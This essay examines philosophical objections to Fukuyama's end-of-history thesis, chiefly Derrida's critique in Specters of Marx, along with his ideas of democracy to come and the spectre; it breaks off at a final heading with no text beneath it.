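# Philosophical objections to the end of history, from Derrida to the pluralist liberals

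## What the end-of-history thesis claims

The end of history is the idea that political development has a last stage, after which events continue but the basic principles of government cannot be improved. Its best-known modern defender is Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist. He published *The End of History?* (1989) in the magazine The National Interest in the summer of 1989, when he was deputy director of the State Department's policy planning staff. He suggested that liberal democracy might be the "final form of human government". He later developed this suggestion into a theory of history and of human nature in *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992).

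Such an arrangement can be called a final order, meaning that its defenders regard it as the last one humanity will have reason to adopt. Because the definition concerns reasons, people can abandon a final order through folly or under duress without showing that it was not final.

The philosophical objections come from critics who have little in common. Jacques Derrida, the French founder of deconstruction, attacked the reasoning behind the thesis. Perry Anderson, a Marxist historian, took the thesis more seriously than most of its critics and asked what could replace liberal democracy. Isaiah Berlin, the liberal philosopher, had argued long before 1989 that the idea of a perfect society makes no sense. A later group of democratic theorists, the agonists, hold that politics cannot survive without conflict.

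The idea that history could have an end predates Fukuyama. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel saw history as a single process in which societies break down over their own contradictions and give way to more rational ones, until a form of state appears without such contradictions. Marx kept this structure but put communism at the end. Fukuyama took his version from Alexandre Kojève, a Russian émigré who taught a seminar on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s. Kojève declared, with some mischief, that history had ended in 1806, when Napoleon beat Prussia at Jena and carried the principles of the French Revolution into Germany. He saw everything since then, including the world wars, as the slow spread of principles that nobody could improve on. He later became a French trade official and helped set up the European Economic Community, and according to *Francis Fukuyama Postpones the End of History*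 (Menand, 2018), he liked to say that he was presiding over the end of history.

Fukuyama's thesis combines three claims: that societies tend toward liberal democracy, that its ideal "could not be improved on", and that it satisfies the desire for recognition. The claims are easier to judge separately, since any of them could be true while the others are false.

### Where societies are heading

In the 1992 book, Fukuyama asks whether there is a coherent History that will lead "the greater part of humanity" to liberal democracy. He answers yes, on economic and psychological grounds. The economic argument starts from natural science, which he picks because nearly everyone agrees that it accumulates. Science confers military advantages, so a state that wants to stay independent has to modernise. It also determines what an economy can produce, and countries that want those goods end up with cities,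 central governments, mass schooling and work organised by function instead of by tribe or family. He thinks central planning could bring a country to the industrial level of Europe in the 1950s but could not run an economy that depends on information and innovation.

This argument explains why societies move toward capitalism but, as Fukuyama admits, not why they become democratic. Meiji Japan, Bismarck's Germany and Singapore at the time he wrote all combined advanced capitalism with authoritarian rule, and he grants that such states sometimes grow faster than democracies can.

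In the 1989 essay, Fukuyama had put ideas first. He attacked materialist explanations of history, both Marxist and free-market, and borrowed Max Weber's example of peasants who worked less when a landowner raised the piece rate, because they valued leisure more than income. He argued that ideas remake the material world in the long run, so liberalism's victory among ideas mattered more than its patchy record in practice. The book relies much more on economics, and Fukuyama (2006), in *After the "end of history"*, an afterword to the second paperback edition, relies on it more still. Past an income of roughly $6,000 a head, he writes, a country is likely to have a propertied middle class, more education and a complex civil society, all of which feed the demand for a say in government. But he calls his view "only weakly deterministic", since leaders and voters can still disrupt the trend.

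*Fukuyama Fails to Answer the Basic Questions of Liberal Political Theory*, published in Liberal Currents, questions whether past trends are good evidence for the future, since an observer in 1940 would have been deeply pessimistic about liberal democracy. Fukuyama can't meet this objection by counting democracies, because their number can fall. He needs a mechanism that explains the trend. He admits that the economic half of his mechanism doesn't lead all the way to political liberty, so the psychological half must explain the rest.

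### An ideal that nobody could improve

Fukuyama claims that the liberal democratic ideal could not be improved on, not that the United States, France or Switzerland is a just society. He attributes their injustices to the incomplete application of liberty and equality, which he considers sound principles. In the essay, for example, he writes that black poverty in the United States is a legacy of slavery and racism that persisted after formal abolition, not a product of liberalism. His claim depends on this distinction between a bad principle and a good one incompletely applied, but a determined defender could use the same distinction to excuse almost anything.

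The essay also argues that a serious challenge to liberalism would have to point to a "contradiction" in human life that liberalism cannot resolve but some other political and economic structure could. Fukuyama applies this test to fascism, communism and nationalism. Fascism promised to cure the weakness and rootlessness of liberal societies with a strong national state, but it lost its appeal once it had led to ruin. Communism addressed the conflict between capital and labour, which he thought the West had settled, a verdict he defends in a few sentences. Most nationalist movements want only independence from somebody else, so a liberal state can accommodate them.

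In discussing religion, Fukuyama concedes that there is an "emptiness at the core of liberalism" and calls it a defect. He sets it aside because he doubts that politics could mend it, and because an Islamic state, the only theocratic alternative on offer, has little appeal for people who are not Muslims. On this test, a flaw counts against the liberal ideal only if a competitor would do better, so passing it shows that liberal democracy is unbeaten, which is less than showing that it is best. The Nation's *Getting to Denmark* takes the thesis in this weaker sense, as the claim that no viable alternatives remained. The 1989 test does not support the stronger wording of 1992.

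Fukuyama also says in the afterword that liberty and equality are in "perpetual tension", and that each democracy has to trade one against the other; Europeans tend to choose more equality and Americans more liberty. He treats this as a difference of degree within a single ideal, but does not ask whether two principles in tension can form one ideal that could be complete.

### Recognition

Recognition is other people's acknowledgement that one has worth. Fukuyama traces the desire for it to *thymos*, or spiritedness, which Plato described as one of three parts of the soul, alongside desire and reason. Thymos is the source of the anger people feel when others rate them too low, the shame they feel when they fall short of their own standards, and the pride they feel when others judge their worth correctly.

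Fukuyama takes from Hegel a story about where the desire for recognition leads. Two people risk their lives in a fight for prestige alone, until one gives in and becomes the other's slave. Neither is satisfied, because the slave gets no recognition and the master gets it only from someone he does not regard as fully human. Aristocratic societies had this defect through most of history, until the American and French revolutions removed it. Citizens became their own masters and recognised each other's dignity, which the state confirmed by granting rights.

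For Fukuyama, economic motives don't fully explain why people want democracy. If people had only desire and reason, he argues, they would have been content in Franco's Spain or in South Korea under the generals, where markets worked and incomes rose. They were not content, because they also wanted governments that treated them as adults.

Recognition also connects the other two claims. If the desire for it drives political change, and liberal democracy gives it to everyone, then societies will move toward liberal democracy and have no reason to move on. Without recognition, Fukuyama is left with a trend he can only partly explain and an ideal that happens to have lasted longer than its competitors. It is therefore fair to challenge him on this point. Menand complains that he turns Plato's device for assigning roles in an imaginary city into biology, and that he assumes throughout that Western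 thought is universal thought. Fukuyama himself worries that his argument depends on a fixed human nature. He told Walker, in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, that human rights are embedded in human nature, and that changing human nature would change those rights. In the afterword he therefore lists biotechnology among the serious challenges to his thesis, along with political Islam, the lack of democracy above the nation-state and the difficulty of building competent states in poor countries.

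### Why wars and coups do not settle it

Early critics of Fukuyama cited the Tiananmen crackdown, the Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and even the fall of the Berlin Wall as proof that history was still going on. Fukuyama replied that he had been writing about History with a capital H, the evolution of the principles on which people organise societies. In the essay, he had forecast terrorism, wars of national liberation, and a high and "perhaps rising" level of ethnic and nationalist violence. He also did not expect every country to become a successful liberal society. His thesis required only that countries "end their ideological pretensions" to represent something higher.

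Whether a coup challenges the thesis therefore depends on how its leaders justify it. Generals who seize power to restore order and promise elections later have not proposed a rival to the liberal principle. A government would challenge the thesis if it claimed to have found a better principle for people everywhere and persuaded many of them.

This defence works fairly well for the claim about the ideal, but much less well for the claim about direction. A trend can survive setbacks but not an endless run of them, so surveys of the world's regimes are relevant evidence. The essay also made forecasts that events could contradict. Fukuyama wrote that Chinese expansionism had "virtually disappeared", that territorial conquest had lost all legitimacy, and that large-scale war between states was growing less likely. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is hard to reconcile with that picture, though it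 does not settle whether anyone has a better principle of government than the liberal one.

### The last man

Fukuyama had misgivings from the start, and on the final page of the essay he calls the end of history "a very sad time". He expected the great ideological struggles, which had demanded courage and imagination, to give way to economic calculation, the solving of technical problems and the upkeep of "the museum of human history". He wondered whether centuries of boredom might get history started again.

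In the book, Fukuyama represents this worry with the last man, Friedrich Nietzsche's name for someone who has given up pride for comfort and no longer wants to be better than anybody. He discusses the last man while asking whether the recognition that democracies offer is, in Kojève's phrase, "completely satisfying". Critics on the left say no, because capitalism leaves some people relatively poor and so invisible to their fellow citizens. Fukuyama thinks the complaint from the right is stronger. Universal equality satisfies people's desire to be acknowledged as equals, which he calls isothymia, but it may frustrate the desire some also have to be acknowledged as superior, which he calls megalothymia.

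Democracies have outlets for ambition. The reconstruction in Liberal Currents mentions politicians such as Roosevelt, who could dominate public life without becoming tyrants. In his introduction, Fukuyama leaves open whether such outlets are enough. He poses a series of questions, the last about men who start fighting for prestige again, "this time with modern weapons". If that fear is justified, liberal democracy faces more danger as it becomes more successful.

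### Triumphalism, and what he says now

According to *Shaping Ends* (McCarney 1993), *The End of History and the Last Man* was already commonly seen as a celebration of the triumph of the West. In his 2006 afterword, Fukuyama replies that he never made a case for American power, and he rejects the label "jingoistic triumphalism". He argues that the European Union embodies the end of history far more fully than the United States, because Europeans are trying to get beyond sovereignty and power politics while Americans remain attached to both. In his response to a symposium on the afterword, however, he called the EU a noble effort that would not be much of a model for the rest of the world.

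The anthropologist David Scott, who took part in the same symposium, found the disavowal "less than convincing". Scott (2006), in *Fukuyama's crossroads*, quotes the book's closing image of mankind as a wagon train in which some wagons get stuck, "Indians" attack others, and most eventually reach the same town. He adds that in 1997 Fukuyama signed on to the Project for the New American Century, a group that urged American global leadership. These points count against Fukuyama's tone and his politics of those years more than against the thesis, which doesn't depend on American authorship or military power. But Scott has a point about the genre, because saying that nobody could improve on an ideal praises it, and framing the claim in Hegel's terms doesn't make it neutral.

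In *Making History End, Again* (LA Review of Books, 2022), Andrew Koppelman judged that Fukuyama "hasn't budged an inch". In a 2025 interview with IAI, *Francis Fukuyama warns Trump is not a realist*, Fukuyama was still defending the thesis against critics who cited the spread of autocracy and the rise of China. His memoir, *In the Realm of the Last Man*, came out in September 2026 and takes its name from the neglected half of the title *The End of History and the Last Man*. A review in Hindustan Times, *In the Realm of the Last Man by Francis Fukuyama*, quotes his complaint that the people who ask him to recant have read only the earlier book's title and missed its closing chapters, where he suggested that History "had simply paused". He now explains populism as a revolt against the "flattened horizons" of liberal life, driven by humiliation as well as hardship.

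He went further in an interview with Prospect about the memoir, saying that the end of history may turn out to be "a sort of cyclical thing". He argued that people who have lived under a dictatorship believe in liberalism. A generation without that experience, like young Poles who can imagine that Brussels is the real dictatorship, may experiment with illiberal government, learn how bad it is and return to liberalism. In an Aarhus University interview, *Fukuyama* (2026), he made the related point that citizens who do not understand the theory behind their institutions will not act to protect them.

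The revision weakens Fukuyama's thesis more than it first seems to. Liberal democracy remains the ideal, since every cycle ends with people deciding that nothing else is better. But the claim about history's direction is weaker, because societies now keep returning to liberal democracy and leaving it. The claim about recognition is weakened most, because if people's belief in liberalism depends on remembering a recent time without it, then equal recognition does not satisfy them by itself.

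The Hindustan Times reviewer objects that a thesis becomes hard to disprove when its author can describe every authoritarian reversal as a pause. But according to *Από το τέλος της ιστορίας στον τελευταίο άνθρωπο*, a summary of a Guardian interview on the Greek site Newsbomb, Fukuyama said he would admit he was wrong if China's authoritarian model proved more successful than liberal democracy.

### What an objector could try to show

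In *A Reply to My Critics*, published the winter after the essay appeared, Fukuyama (1989) wrote that none of the objections so far struck him as decisive, and that nobody had raised the objections that might have been.

A critic may accept every fact that Fukuyama reports but deny that his conclusion follows, for instance because Fukuyama switches between what has happened and what ought to happen as it suits him. Derrida's objection is of this kind. If this objection succeeds, liberal democracy may still be the best arrangement available, but Fukuyama has given no good reason to call it final.

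A critic could instead present a rival order that meets a need liberal democracy cannot. Anderson demands that opponents of the thesis do this or concede a good deal to it. Such a critic can accept the thesis's reasoning, because the objection depends on whether the alternative exists and would work.

Berlin objects to the ideal itself. If genuine values conflict, no society could realise all of them together, and "could not be improved on", like "the largest number", describes nothing. His objection might not affect the more modest claim that no available alternative surpasses liberal democracy.

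The agonists can allow that people might bring about the settled liberal order that Fukuyama describes. They object that achieving it would be self-defeating, because a democracy in which nobody seriously contests the basic terms has lost what made it democratic. This objection resembles Fukuyama's fear of the last man, but the agonists worry that citizens will be silenced rather than bored.

A critic can't simply combine these objections. A critic who thinks the ideal is incoherent can't also argue that a rival would realise it better, and if a working rival exists, there is no need to show that Fukuyama's argument was invalid.

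## Derrida's argument that the thesis confuses fact and ideal

Jacques Derrida answered Fukuyama in a lecture on 22 and 23 April 1993 at the "Whither Marxism?" conference at the University of California, Riverside. In *Specters of Marx*, the expanded version of the lecture, Derrida (1994) accuses Fukuyama of counting events as evidence only when they support his thesis.

Derrida did not regret the fall of the Soviet Union. As a student in Paris in the 1950s, he resisted heavy pressure to join the Communist Party. In 1981 the Czechoslovak authorities jailed him in Prague on drug charges that, according to Kamuf, they had engineered, and he thought at the time that such barbarism might last for centuries. He did not consider Fukuyama a fool either, and wrote that Fukuyama's book was "not as bad or as naive" as its admirers' use of it might suggest.

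### A victory with a date and an ideal without one

Derrida begins with how Fukuyama handles counterevidence. On the page where Fukuyama concludes that history is leading most of humanity to liberal democracy, he admits that the world wars, Nazism, Stalinism and Pol Pot give reason to doubt it. But he treats these as "empirical" events, no number of which can refute the direction in which humanity is ideally moving.

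Yet Fukuyama's good news also includes claims about what happened, and where. He writes that in the last quarter of the twentieth century, the dictatorships of the right and the left turned out to be much weaker than they looked. He also finds an "important truth" in Kojève's assertion that postwar America and the European Community embodied Hegel's state of universal recognition. Without these claims, Fukuyama would have had no more reason to announce the end of history in 1989 than in 1889.

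Other facts count against the announcement. Derrida points out that neither the United States nor the European Community had come close to a perfect liberal democracy. He mentions the trade wars between and within these blocs, the quarrels over the GATT (the treaty that then governed world trade) and the foreign debt of poor countries. To answer such facts, Fukuyama relies on his distinction between sound principles and their incomplete application.

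Derrida calls Fukuyama's use of historical events a sleight of hand. Fukuyama accepts events as evidence when he needs them to confirm the defeat of the Marxist states, but rejects them when they would force him to blame the liberal ideal for the evils of the capitalist world. The fall of the Berlin Wall can refute communism only if events can refute an ideal, and in that case Fukuyama has to explain why poverty and wars don't count against liberalism.

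Derrida argues that the same double standard affects what Fukuyama means by an ideal. For Kant's followers, a regulative ideal guides action although no actual state of affairs ever meets it. People can approach such an ideal forever, so it does not bring history to an end. Fukuyama's ideal resembles this when he says that the trend toward liberalism will win "in the long run". But he also thinks history is over because the ideal has already arrived, if only as an ideal. Derrida concludes that Fukuyama treats the ideal as both infinite and finite.

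Fukuyama appeals to human nature to avoid this problem. He writes that history is an abstraction rather than a catalogue of everything that happened, and that people need a permanent standard to separate important events from unimportant ones. He proposes "man as man" as that standard. Derrida objects that Hegel, on whom Fukuyama relies, was not a philosopher of a fixed human nature, and that Fukuyama hardly asks where this concept of man comes from. One could add that if the standard determines which events matter, it is no surprise that those events support it.

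Hirst and Houseman (2019), in *The Anachronism of Hope*, endorse the charge but reverse its terms, reading the claim that the ideal has become actual as a claim that what exists is ideal. This describes some of Fukuyama's admirers very well, but whether it describes Fukuyama depends on whether he has a principled reason for treating the two systems differently, and Derrida assumes he has none.

### When a failure counts against an ideal

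Since the complaint is about unequal treatment, the natural test is to apply one rule to both systems. If failures never counted against an ideal, every ideal would be protected, including those of fascism, but if they always counted, we would have to condemn every ideal that anyone has tried to follow.

A more useful rule is that a failure counts against an ideal to the extent that following the ideal more fully would reproduce or worsen the failure. If following it more fully would cure the failure, the blame falls on the people who stopped short. But if people try to realise an ideal many times, under different conditions, and the same disaster follows each time, that is evidence that the ideal is impracticable, even if the disaster was never part of it.

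Communism does badly under this rule, though not on every point. If Fukuyama is right that central planners cannot run an economy built on information and innovation, more planning would have made things worse, so the economic failure counts against planning. He also holds that communism offered people "a gravely defective form of recognition". This counts against Lenin's idea of a party that rules in the workers' name, since applying that idea more strictly would treat citizens even less like adults. Marx's classless society is a harder case, because it was supposed to have no secret police, and eventually no state. Here the supplement applies, because communists came to rule countries as different as Russia, China and Cuba, and all three became one-party states.

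Fukuyama relies on more than the fact that the communist states collapsed. He also gives an account of why they failed that refers to their principles. The weakest point in Derrida's case is that he hardly engages with this account.

Liberal democracy clearly does better on racial injustice, because its principle of equality forbids such injustice and applying the principle more fully would reduce it. Unemployment is less clear, because Fukuyama's ideal combines liberty with equality. Unemployment may result from the ideal itself if liberty includes a free market in labour, but it shows that the ideal has not been fully applied if equality includes a claim to a decent life. A defender who can choose whichever principle clears the ideal of blame can never be proved wrong. Fukuyama would have to specify how far his ideal includes a free market before he could exempt it from blame for the effects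 of markets.

The best evidence against the liberal ideal comes from Fukuyama's own book. As McCarney shows, late in the book Fukuyama finds recognition by the state too impersonal and looks for a warmer kind in families, associations and local communities. He then finds that liberal principles weaken these groups. Equality works against the exclusiveness that holds a strong community together, liberty allows members to leave when membership no longer benefits them, and markets "tend to atomize and separate people". Applying liberal principles more fully would weaken communities further. Under the rule, then, the loss of community is a flaw in the principles themselves, which Fukuyama denies in his introduction.

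McCarney concludes that Fukuyama's book contains two irreconcilable official doctrines. According to one, history has ended in capitalist democracy. According to the other, no regime satisfies everyone, and the dissatisfied can always start history again. This inconsistency differs from the one Derrida found and is perhaps more damaging, because Fukuyama can't resolve it by separating facts from ideals. But it doesn't show that some other system would satisfy people better.

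The rule applies to Derrida as well. He separates a "spirit" of Marxist critique, which he wants to keep, from Marxism as a metaphysical system, as a method, and as the machinery of parties and states. This protects that spirit from what Marxists did, much as Fukuyama protects liberal principles from what liberal states do. Derrida is at least even-handed, since he gives the democratic promise and the communist promise the same protection, but as a result no historical event can count against either one. Rustin gives a related warning from the left in *No Exit from Capitalism*, arguing that socialism owed its strength to its claims about history, so socialists who dismiss Fukuyama because the future is unpredictable are dismissing much of their own tradition.

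### Whether the two claims can stand together

Fukuyama's best reply is that he makes two claims and both can be true. In *Reflections on the end of history, five years later* (1995), he complains that critics have confused his empirical claim, about where societies are heading, with his normative claim, that liberal democratic institutions are just or adequate. He says that "the end of history" refers to the normative claim.

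Someone can reasonably hold two such claims together. A doctor may believe that a vaccine is the best one possible and that more people are taking it every year. If uptake falls, she has to give up the second belief but not the first.

The distinction also answers some of Derrida's points. An ideal can have a date because somebody has to formulate it, though carrying it out may take centuries. Kojève put the date at 1806 for this sort of reason. "Embody" is also ambiguous, since a constitution can embody the principle that citizens have equal standing even where officials violate that principle every day. So Derrida's charge fails if it is that Fukuyama contradicts himself merely by speaking of both an event and an ideal.

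Fukuyama's reply that he was speaking of principles does not answer the charge of selective evidence. He says in the same article that the normative judgement is "critically dependent on empirical evidence", although it finally rests on grounds beyond experience. His example of such evidence is how well capitalist and socialist economies work. Mass unemployment and debt crises are also evidence of how well an economic system works, so he can't count only the evidence that favours capitalism. He may be able to show that these problems are less serious than the failures of planning, or that liberal governments can correct them, but he has to argue for it.

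He also criticizes his accusers, writing that postmodern critics have not come to terms with what their doubts about any foundation for liberal democracy would do to liberal societies. He grants that Nietzsche and Heidegger put that foundation in jeopardy long before Derrida. His worry may be fair, but it has no bearing on whether he weighs evidence evenly.

The comparative test from Fukuyama's 1989 essay would serve him better. Twenty-five years later, in a passage quoted by the blog Outside the Beltway, he denied that the most serious threat to his hypothesis was a "higher, better model" that would supersede liberal democracy. If the test is whether a better system is available, the events of 1989 can count against communism without making liberal democracy immune, because the people who left communism had a better system to turn to. But Fukuyama could then make only the weaker claim that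 liberal democracy has not yet been surpassed.

### Gospel and mourning

Derrida argues that a book with these faults became such a success because it works as ideology, in the Marxist sense of a set of ideas that makes the position of the powerful look like the truth about the world. He describes a "dominant discourse" that politicians, the mass media and academics produce together, each amplifying the others. He knows he is borrowing a Marxist concept to criticise people who say Marxism is finished, and he concedes that those who find this circular "would not be altogether wrong".

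Derrida begins with Fukuyama's language. Fukuyama writes of "good news", which is what the word gospel means, and says that modern science leads humanity to the gates of the "Promised Land" of liberal democracy but not into it. Derrida thinks these images matter to the argument. The Promised Land, which Moses saw but never entered, corresponds to the economic half of the argument, which stops short of political liberty. The good news belongs to the half about recognition, which accounts for the remaining step to liberal democracy. Fukuyama relies on a Christian Hegel for that half, and Derrida quotes his statement that the French Revolution took the Christian vision of a free and equal society and "implanted it here on earth". Derrida also notes how easily Fukuyama sets aside the Islamic world as an exception to the general consensus. He infers that the state at the end of history is a Christian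 state.

Some of this is overstated. The English text of *Specters of Marx* quotes Fukuyama as announcing that "the good news has come", but Fukuyama wrote "good news has come", just after remarking that people had grown used to bad news. Without the article, the phrase sounds much less like scripture. Derrida himself warns against overinterpreting. And adopting an idea of Christian origin doesn't make a state Christian.

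There is a better version of the objection. *Why history didn't end* (2019), from the British religion think tank Theos, describes the thesis as a "fully-realised eschatology". Eschatology is the theology of last things, and a realised one holds that they have already arrived. Derrida objects that Fukuyama declares the promise of liberation fulfilled, and that he borrows the authority of a religious story about all humanity for the institutions of a few countries. He doesn't object to the promise itself, since he thinks Marx had one too and wants to keep it. The objection is a fair criticism of Fukuyama's rhetoric, but it would count against his argument only if he had no other grounds for thinking that people everywhere want recognition.

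Derrida's second piece of evidence is the mood of the time. He compares the celebrations after 1989 to what Freud called the triumphant phase of mourning, in which the bereaved person is elated instead of sad. People kept repeating, like an incantation, that Marx and communism were dead, and Derrida suggests they weren't sure. He compares them to a coroner who certifies a death "in order to inflict it", and he thinks the repetition hid from them how fragile their own system was. He says a worried West bought Fukuyama's book the way people buy sugar and oil at the first rumours of war.

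This is a diagnosis of an audience, and it is hard to see what evidence would count against it. If the victors had been calm, Derrida could have said they were repressing their anxiety. The diagnosis also fits Fukuyama poorly, since he called the end of history a very sad time and ended his book in doubt. Derrida partly admits this when he says it would be neither just nor interesting to blame Fukuyama for what became of his book. The most triumphant line Derrida quotes, that history has "refuted and buried" every obstacle to mutual recognition, is from Fukuyama's teacher, Allan Bloom. Hirst and Houseman observe that by 2019 liberal triumphalism had given way to anxiety and unrest, but one would expect that change whether the earlier confidence had been covering something up or had been sincere until bad news arrived.

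### The ten plagues

Against the good news Derrida sets a list of what he calls the plagues of the new world order. The number and the word both recall Exodus, which suits a reply to somebody who has mentioned the Promised Land. They are:

1. unemployment, which new technology and worldwide competition have changed so much that he thinks it needs another name;
2. the exclusion of homeless citizens from democratic life, and the expulsion of exiles, stateless people and immigrants;
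3. economic war among the countries of the European Community, and between them, Eastern Europe, the United States and Japan;
4. the contradictions of the free market, in which rich states want open trade but protect their own citizens from cheap labour abroad;
5. foreign debt, which starves a large part of humanity or drives it to despair, and so shuts it out of the market;
6. the arms industry and arms trade, which Western democracies can't cut back without adding to unemployment;
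7. the spread of nuclear weapons, which the countries that claim to fear it help to maintain;
8. wars between ethnic groups, which feed on an archaic idea of community, native soil and blood;
9. mafias and drug cartels, "phantom-States" that have worked their way into economies and governments;
10. the state of international law, which depends on European concepts of sovereignty and which powerful states apply unequally.

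Derrida offers two ways to read the list of plagues. The first, which he says stays within Fukuyama's own logic, treats them as a gap between reality and a sound ideal, which people should use Marxist criticism to narrow. The second treats them as a reason to question the ideal itself, including its ideas of the market, political representation, human rights and equality. He refuses to choose between the two, because he thinks that only measuring the gap leads to fatalism about it, and that only questioning the ideal leads to abstract dogma.

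But one can choose case by case, and the rule about failures helps. Ethnic war and organised crime belong mostly to the first reading, because liberal principles forbid both. Nuclear weapons spread through rivalry between states, liberal or not. Unemployment and the contradictions of trade are closer to the second reading, since competition is part of the ideal as Fukuyama understands it.

The second plague is the most awkward for Fukuyama. In his account, the state recognises people's dignity by granting rights to citizens. A stateless person has no state to do this, and a country could treat its own citizens perfectly while deporting her. Either the ideal covers her, in which case the system of separate liberal states is not final, or it doesn't, and the recognition it offers is not universal. Derrida's tenth plague raises the same problem, which Fukuyama partly acknowledged in 2006 when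 he listed the lack of democracy above the nation-state among the challenges to his thesis.

### More people than ever, or a larger share

Derrida sums up the state of the world in a testable claim. He writes that never before, "in absolute figures", have so many people "been subjugated, starved, or exterminated on the earth". He adds that no degree of progress allows anyone to ignore this.

The words "in absolute figures" matter because the world's population has grown so much. About a billion people were alive in 1800, about five and a half billion when Derrida spoke, and more than eight billion are alive now. If eight in ten people had been hungry in 1800 and one in ten were hungry today, the number of hungry people would be about 800 million in both cases, but a child born today would have a far better chance of eating.

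Derrida's claim was reasonable for extreme poverty when he made it. By World Bank estimates, roughly two billion people were extremely poor in 1990, more than the world's whole population in 1900. They made up over a third of humanity, whereas most people had been very poor two centuries earlier. So the number was probably near its peak, while the share had fallen a long way. Both have dropped since then. In the mid-2020s, between 700 and 800 million people were extremely poor, depending on the poverty line used, or somewhat under a tenth of the world's population.

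Hunger also fell, though less steadily. The United Nations food agency's estimates dropped from about a billion people around 1990, nearly one in five, to under 700 million in 2024, or about one in twelve. The number was even lower in the 2010s before it rose again. Changes in method make the comparison rough, but the overall decline is not in doubt. Derrida's sentence would be wrong today if applied to poverty or chronic hunger, whether measured in absolute numbers or as a share of the population.

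Other parts of the sentence were doubtful even in 1993. Famine killed far more people around 1960, when tens of millions died in China under a communist government, than in the early 1990s. The mass killings of the 1940s make "exterminated" hard to defend, unless Derrida meant a running total of all the dead, which can only grow. Whether more people were "subjugated" depends on what counts as subjugation, which can't be settled with figures for income and food.

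Derrida counts people instead of percentages because the total is made up of what he calls "innumerable singular sites of suffering", and a hungry person is no less hungry because the population has grown. The absolute number is the right measure of how much help people need, but the percentage is more informative for judging a political or economic order, since it reflects how likely that order is to leave a given person hungry. Even the percentage needs to be compared with what would have happened under another order.

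The fall in poverty since 1992 only partly supports Fukuyama. It fits his claim, made that year, that free markets had produced unprecedented prosperity, including in countries that had been poor at the end of the Second World War. But the largest share of the fall took place in China, which opened its markets and kept its one-party state.

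## Derrida's idea of an open future and its critics

Derrida denies that Fukuyama has good reason to call liberal democracy final, and he also thinks no political arrangement could be final. He argues for this without proposing a better arrangement. Instead, he describes an obligation that every arrangement leaves partly unmet, and he takes great care not to turn it into another goal that history is moving toward.

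### Democracy to come

Every democracy falls short of the idea of democracy. Fukuyama attributes the shortfall to incomplete application of democratic principles, but Derrida thinks it would remain however well a state applied them, because democracy requires both "infinite respect" for each person as a unique individual and equal treatment of everyone, and these conflict. A welfare office needs a rule to treat claimants equally, but any rule ignores most of what is particular about them. If the officials dropped the rule and attended to each life in full, they could no longer show that they had treated any two claimants alike. A better rule would ease the conflict without removing it. Derrida concludes that democracy is a promise no institution can keep in full, and he calls this promise "democracy to come."

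Derrida denies that "democracy to come" is a regime that will arrive later, although the name suggests one. If it were, people could in principle achieve it one day, and history would then end, only later than Fukuyama thought.

Derrida also denies that the open future is a regulative ideal in Kant's sense. This is a finer distinction, since nobody expects to reach a regulative ideal either. Derrida objects that such an ideal still depicts a present moment, although one that never comes. People who hold it already know what perfection would look like and can treat their distance from it as a matter of time. Derrida wants to remove both this picture of perfection and the excuse it gives for delay. In *The Hypothesis, the Context, the Messianic, the Political, the Economic, the Technological*, Critchley (1995) defends him against the complaint that he is promising a future good that never arrives,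 quoting his statement that the demand for justice is "impatient, uncompromising, and unconditional".

Derrida rejects the word "utopia" for much the same reason. In remarks that Critchley quotes, he says that promising is an event that happens here and now. A couple who vow to stay together in sickness don't know whether illness will come, but the vow binds them from the day they make it. Democracy to come is supposed to bind people in the same way, without describing a state of affairs that would end the obligation.

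Derrida overstates how much his idea differs from a regulative ideal. He writes that existing forms of democracy have to be "measured against this promise", and he credits international institutions with "undeniable progress". Anyone who can measure progress has some idea of which direction is better, and that is most of what a regulative ideal provides. Derrida does add the claim that the two demands conflict, so nobody could fully describe the goal. The agonist Chantal Mouffe draws a good deal on this claim.

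### A promise without a saviour

Derrida calls the attitude that goes with this promise the messianic without messianism. In a messianism, believers know who is coming, or at least how to recognise him. Derrida keeps only the expectation that someone will come. He writes of leaving an empty place for an *arrivant*, a newcomer whom nobody can identify in advance, somewhat as Jewish families pour a cup of wine for Elijah at Passover.

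Part of Derrida's motive is political. Judaism, Christianity and Islam each have an account of the last days, and he describes their struggle over "the appropriation of Jerusalem" as the world war of his time. He thinks Marxism contains an expectation of the same form. If one sets aside what each expects, all four share the bare form of a promise of emancipation. He admits that none of them could accept setting its own expectations aside.

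Bensaïd (2005) emphasizes that this waiting is meant to be active. The messiah is late, but people must prepare for him, and their preparation helps to bring him. They can still make appointments, with a lover or with a revolution. Bensaïd compares them to a sentry on watch.

Derrida claims that nobody can deconstruct this promise. To deconstruct a text or an institution is, roughly, to show that it relies on distinctions it cannot sustain. Defenders of a legal order may claim that it rests on right rather than force, for example, although somebody first established it by force. Critics can always deconstruct laws because people made them. But they usually appeal to justice when they do, by arguing that the law wrongs or excludes someone. If they then attack the prevailing definition of justice, they will object that it is unjust. Critics cannot dispose of the demand for justice because every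 criticism relies on it.

Derrida qualifies the claim with a "perhaps", but this has a drawback. Critics could dispute anything definite he said about justice, so his demand for it avoids their objections only while it has no specific content.

The argument shows that a critic needs some standard, but not that all critics need the same one. Abolitionists and planters both appealed to justice, the abolitionists arguing that slavery wronged the slaves and the planters that abolition wronged the planters. If they shared only the word, it is hard to see why Derrida can call the promise behind it *emancipatory*.

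### The spectre

Derrida uses the word "spectre" for something that is neither present nor gone. Hamlet's father is dead, yet his ghost gives Hamlet orders, and Hamlet swears to carry them out. Marx and Engels began the Communist Manifesto by announcing that the spectre of communism was haunting Europe, when no communist state existed but governments had already allied themselves against communism.

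A spectre can come from the past, as a wrong that nobody has put right, or from the future, as a possibility that people already hope for or fear. Derrida thinks the living owe something to the dead and to the unborn, although neither can claim it. The dead include the victims of Marxist governments, millions of ghosts who he says "will keep on protesting in us". This is why he keeps returning to Hamlet's complaint that "the time is out of joint". History would be over if a present had no outstanding debts and no unrealised possibilities, but Derrida denies that there can be such a present.

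Derrida thinks Marx also went wrong here. Marx wanted the spectre of communism to become a "living reality", organised as a party that would take over the state. In Derrida's view, this wish to make the promise fully present helps explain what communists later did with it. Moishe Postone (1998), a theorist of Marx who reviewed the book for the journal History and Theory, notes that Derrida also traces Nazi, fascist and communist rule to fear of the ghost of communism. Postone remarks that this explains the actions of Marxist parties through ideas attributed to Marx. A historian would also consider wars, famines and police forces.

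### Kojève's "must" and a cell in Prague

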